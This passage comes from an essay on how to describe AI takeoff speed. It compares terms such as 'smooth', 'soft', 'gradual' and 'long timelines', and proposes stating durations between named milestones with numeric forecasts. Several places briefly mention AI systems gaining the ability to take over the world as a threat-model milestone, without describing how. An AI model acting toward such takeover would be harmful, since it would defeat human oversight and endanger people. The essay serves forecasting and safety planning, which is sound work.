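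| Long / short | Short | Long | Leaves out jumps, and resembles "long timelines" |

A commenter on Raemon's post objected that "smooth" leaves out the most important thing, which is how long it takes to get from the first AI that could transform the world to AI that is far better than people at everything. Suppose training the first kind takes 3 × 10^33 operations and training the second takes 10^34, a little over three times as many. Companies could make up the difference in a year by buying more chips, and progress would still be smooth. Both systems might still be a long way off, because they need so much computing power. Raemon first thought that "smooth takeoff, long timelines" covered everything that mattered, but became less sure while thinking about it.

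Another reader warned that "smooth", "soft" and "gradual" all still sound as if ordinary people would have time to notice what was happening and control it. Raemon admitted this but didn't want to police every connotation, because it can be hard to tell whether someone who proposes a new term is trying to be clear or to win an argument, and other people would respond with loaded terms of their own. That is a fair worry, but the reader's objection still holds, since "smooth" can suggest safety in ordinary speech, as it does when people describe a flight.

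"Soft" and "hard" have the same problem as "slow" and "fast", because writers already use them to mean different things. Yudkowsky expected a "hard" takeoff to be abrupt, but Alexander's example of one takes a month. Bensinger calls the disaster in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* a "soft" takeoff because AI stalls at around human level, which is different from improving without jumps. A newcomer would still have to find out which meaning each author had in mind.

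"Gradual" and "sudden" clearly describe shape to people who already know that a gradual process can be quick, but most people would expect something gradual to give them time. In a later comment on the post, a reader suggested combining "rapid" or "gradual" with "soon" or "late". "Soon" and "late" are useful because they separate the arrival date from takeoff, but it doesn't help to choose between "rapid" and "gradual" when a takeoff can be both, as the one that ends in mid-2031 is.

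The commenter who cared most about duration was tempted by "long duration" and "short duration" but found them clumsy. "Long takeoff" is shorter but easy to confuse with "long timelines", and Raemon wondered whether the resemblance between "takeoff" and "timelines" was the real problem. "Long timelines" is also ambiguous. One reader complained that some researchers use it to mean that nothing dramatic will happen in the next five years, when most people would take it to mean more than fifty.

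Other readers wanted to name different properties. One thought the most concrete question was whether takeoff would happen inside one company or be spread across many. Another proposed "economic" takeoff for Christiano's view, in which AI transforms the economy before it can take over, and "atomic" takeoff for Yudkowsky's, in which AI could take over without transforming the economy first. These terms describe real disagreements, but an official couldn't use them to work out how many months are available to respond.

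The best objection to every pair of terms is that a choice between two words conveys very little, and people draw the line in different places. One person calls a takeoff slow if it lasts more than ten years, another if it lasts more than six months. A reader replied that "slower" and "faster" still work for comparisons, which is true as long as everyone is comparing the same property between the same milestones.

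### Plain numbers between named milestones

The simplest alternative is to give a unit of time, such as a "months-long" or "decades-long" takeoff. This takes hardly more effort than saying "slow" and prevents the worst misunderstandings. However, it doesn't indicate whether progress includes jumps, and it still depends on what counts as the start and end of takeoff.

The commenter who had objected to every pair of words proposed measuring the time between two milestones for governments. The first is when AI becomes capable enough that senior officials recognize that AGI and superintelligence are approaching, and the second is when some group of AI systems has the ability to take over the world. Any unprecedented government action would have to happen between the two, so the length of this period matters a great deal to anyone planning such action. But both milestones are vague, and they depend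 on who is in office and how well institutions could resist, as well as on AI. Companies could more easily use the period from when AI triples the work their researchers get done to when it can entirely replace top human scientists.

Another suggestion was to measure the time between the first AI incident that kills thousands of people and the first that kills hundreds of millions. Deaths are easier to count than abilities, but people could measure this interval only after the catastrophe they were trying to prevent.

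One reader wrote forecasts as three numbers, each the length in years of one of three successive periods. The numbers are useful only to someone who knows which milestones separate the periods. In mid-2024 the reader's own forecast was 1.5/1/0.5, and a friend's was 4/2/0.1. The friend expected to wait more than twice as long for the last period to begin, but expected it to last about five weeks instead of six months. Calling either forecast "slower" would hide that difference. Other people the reader had talked to would have given something like 20/80/never.

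The duration of a takeoff also doesn't show whether people can keep up. One commenter thought the old debate was largely about how fast AI gets smarter compared with people, who can use AI and learn from it. If people can keep pace with ordinary improvements, the main danger is a single leap too large for them to follow, but calendar speed matters more if they can't. A forecast therefore needs to give the largest expected jump as well as the duration.

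Recall the researcher who tells a government adviser that takeoff will be slow. With invented figures, the same forecast could read:

> If companies keep developing AI as fast as they can, AI will probably be able to do nearly all cognitive work as well as human professionals by 2030. It will then take about two years to become far better than people at nearly all of that work, with an 80% chance that this takes between eight months and seven years. There is a one-in-ten chance that at least one new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index will beat the previous one by more than 10 points.

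Ten points is a little under nine months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. Points on the index are a better unit here than years of progress, because a year's progress covers more points as the pace rises.

The adviser can now see that if parliament waits for AGI before starting on a law that takes two years to pass, the law has about an even chance of coming too late. A second researcher might expect equally small steps but spread them over twenty years. The two researchers would no longer seem to agree, although both might have called their takeoff "slow".
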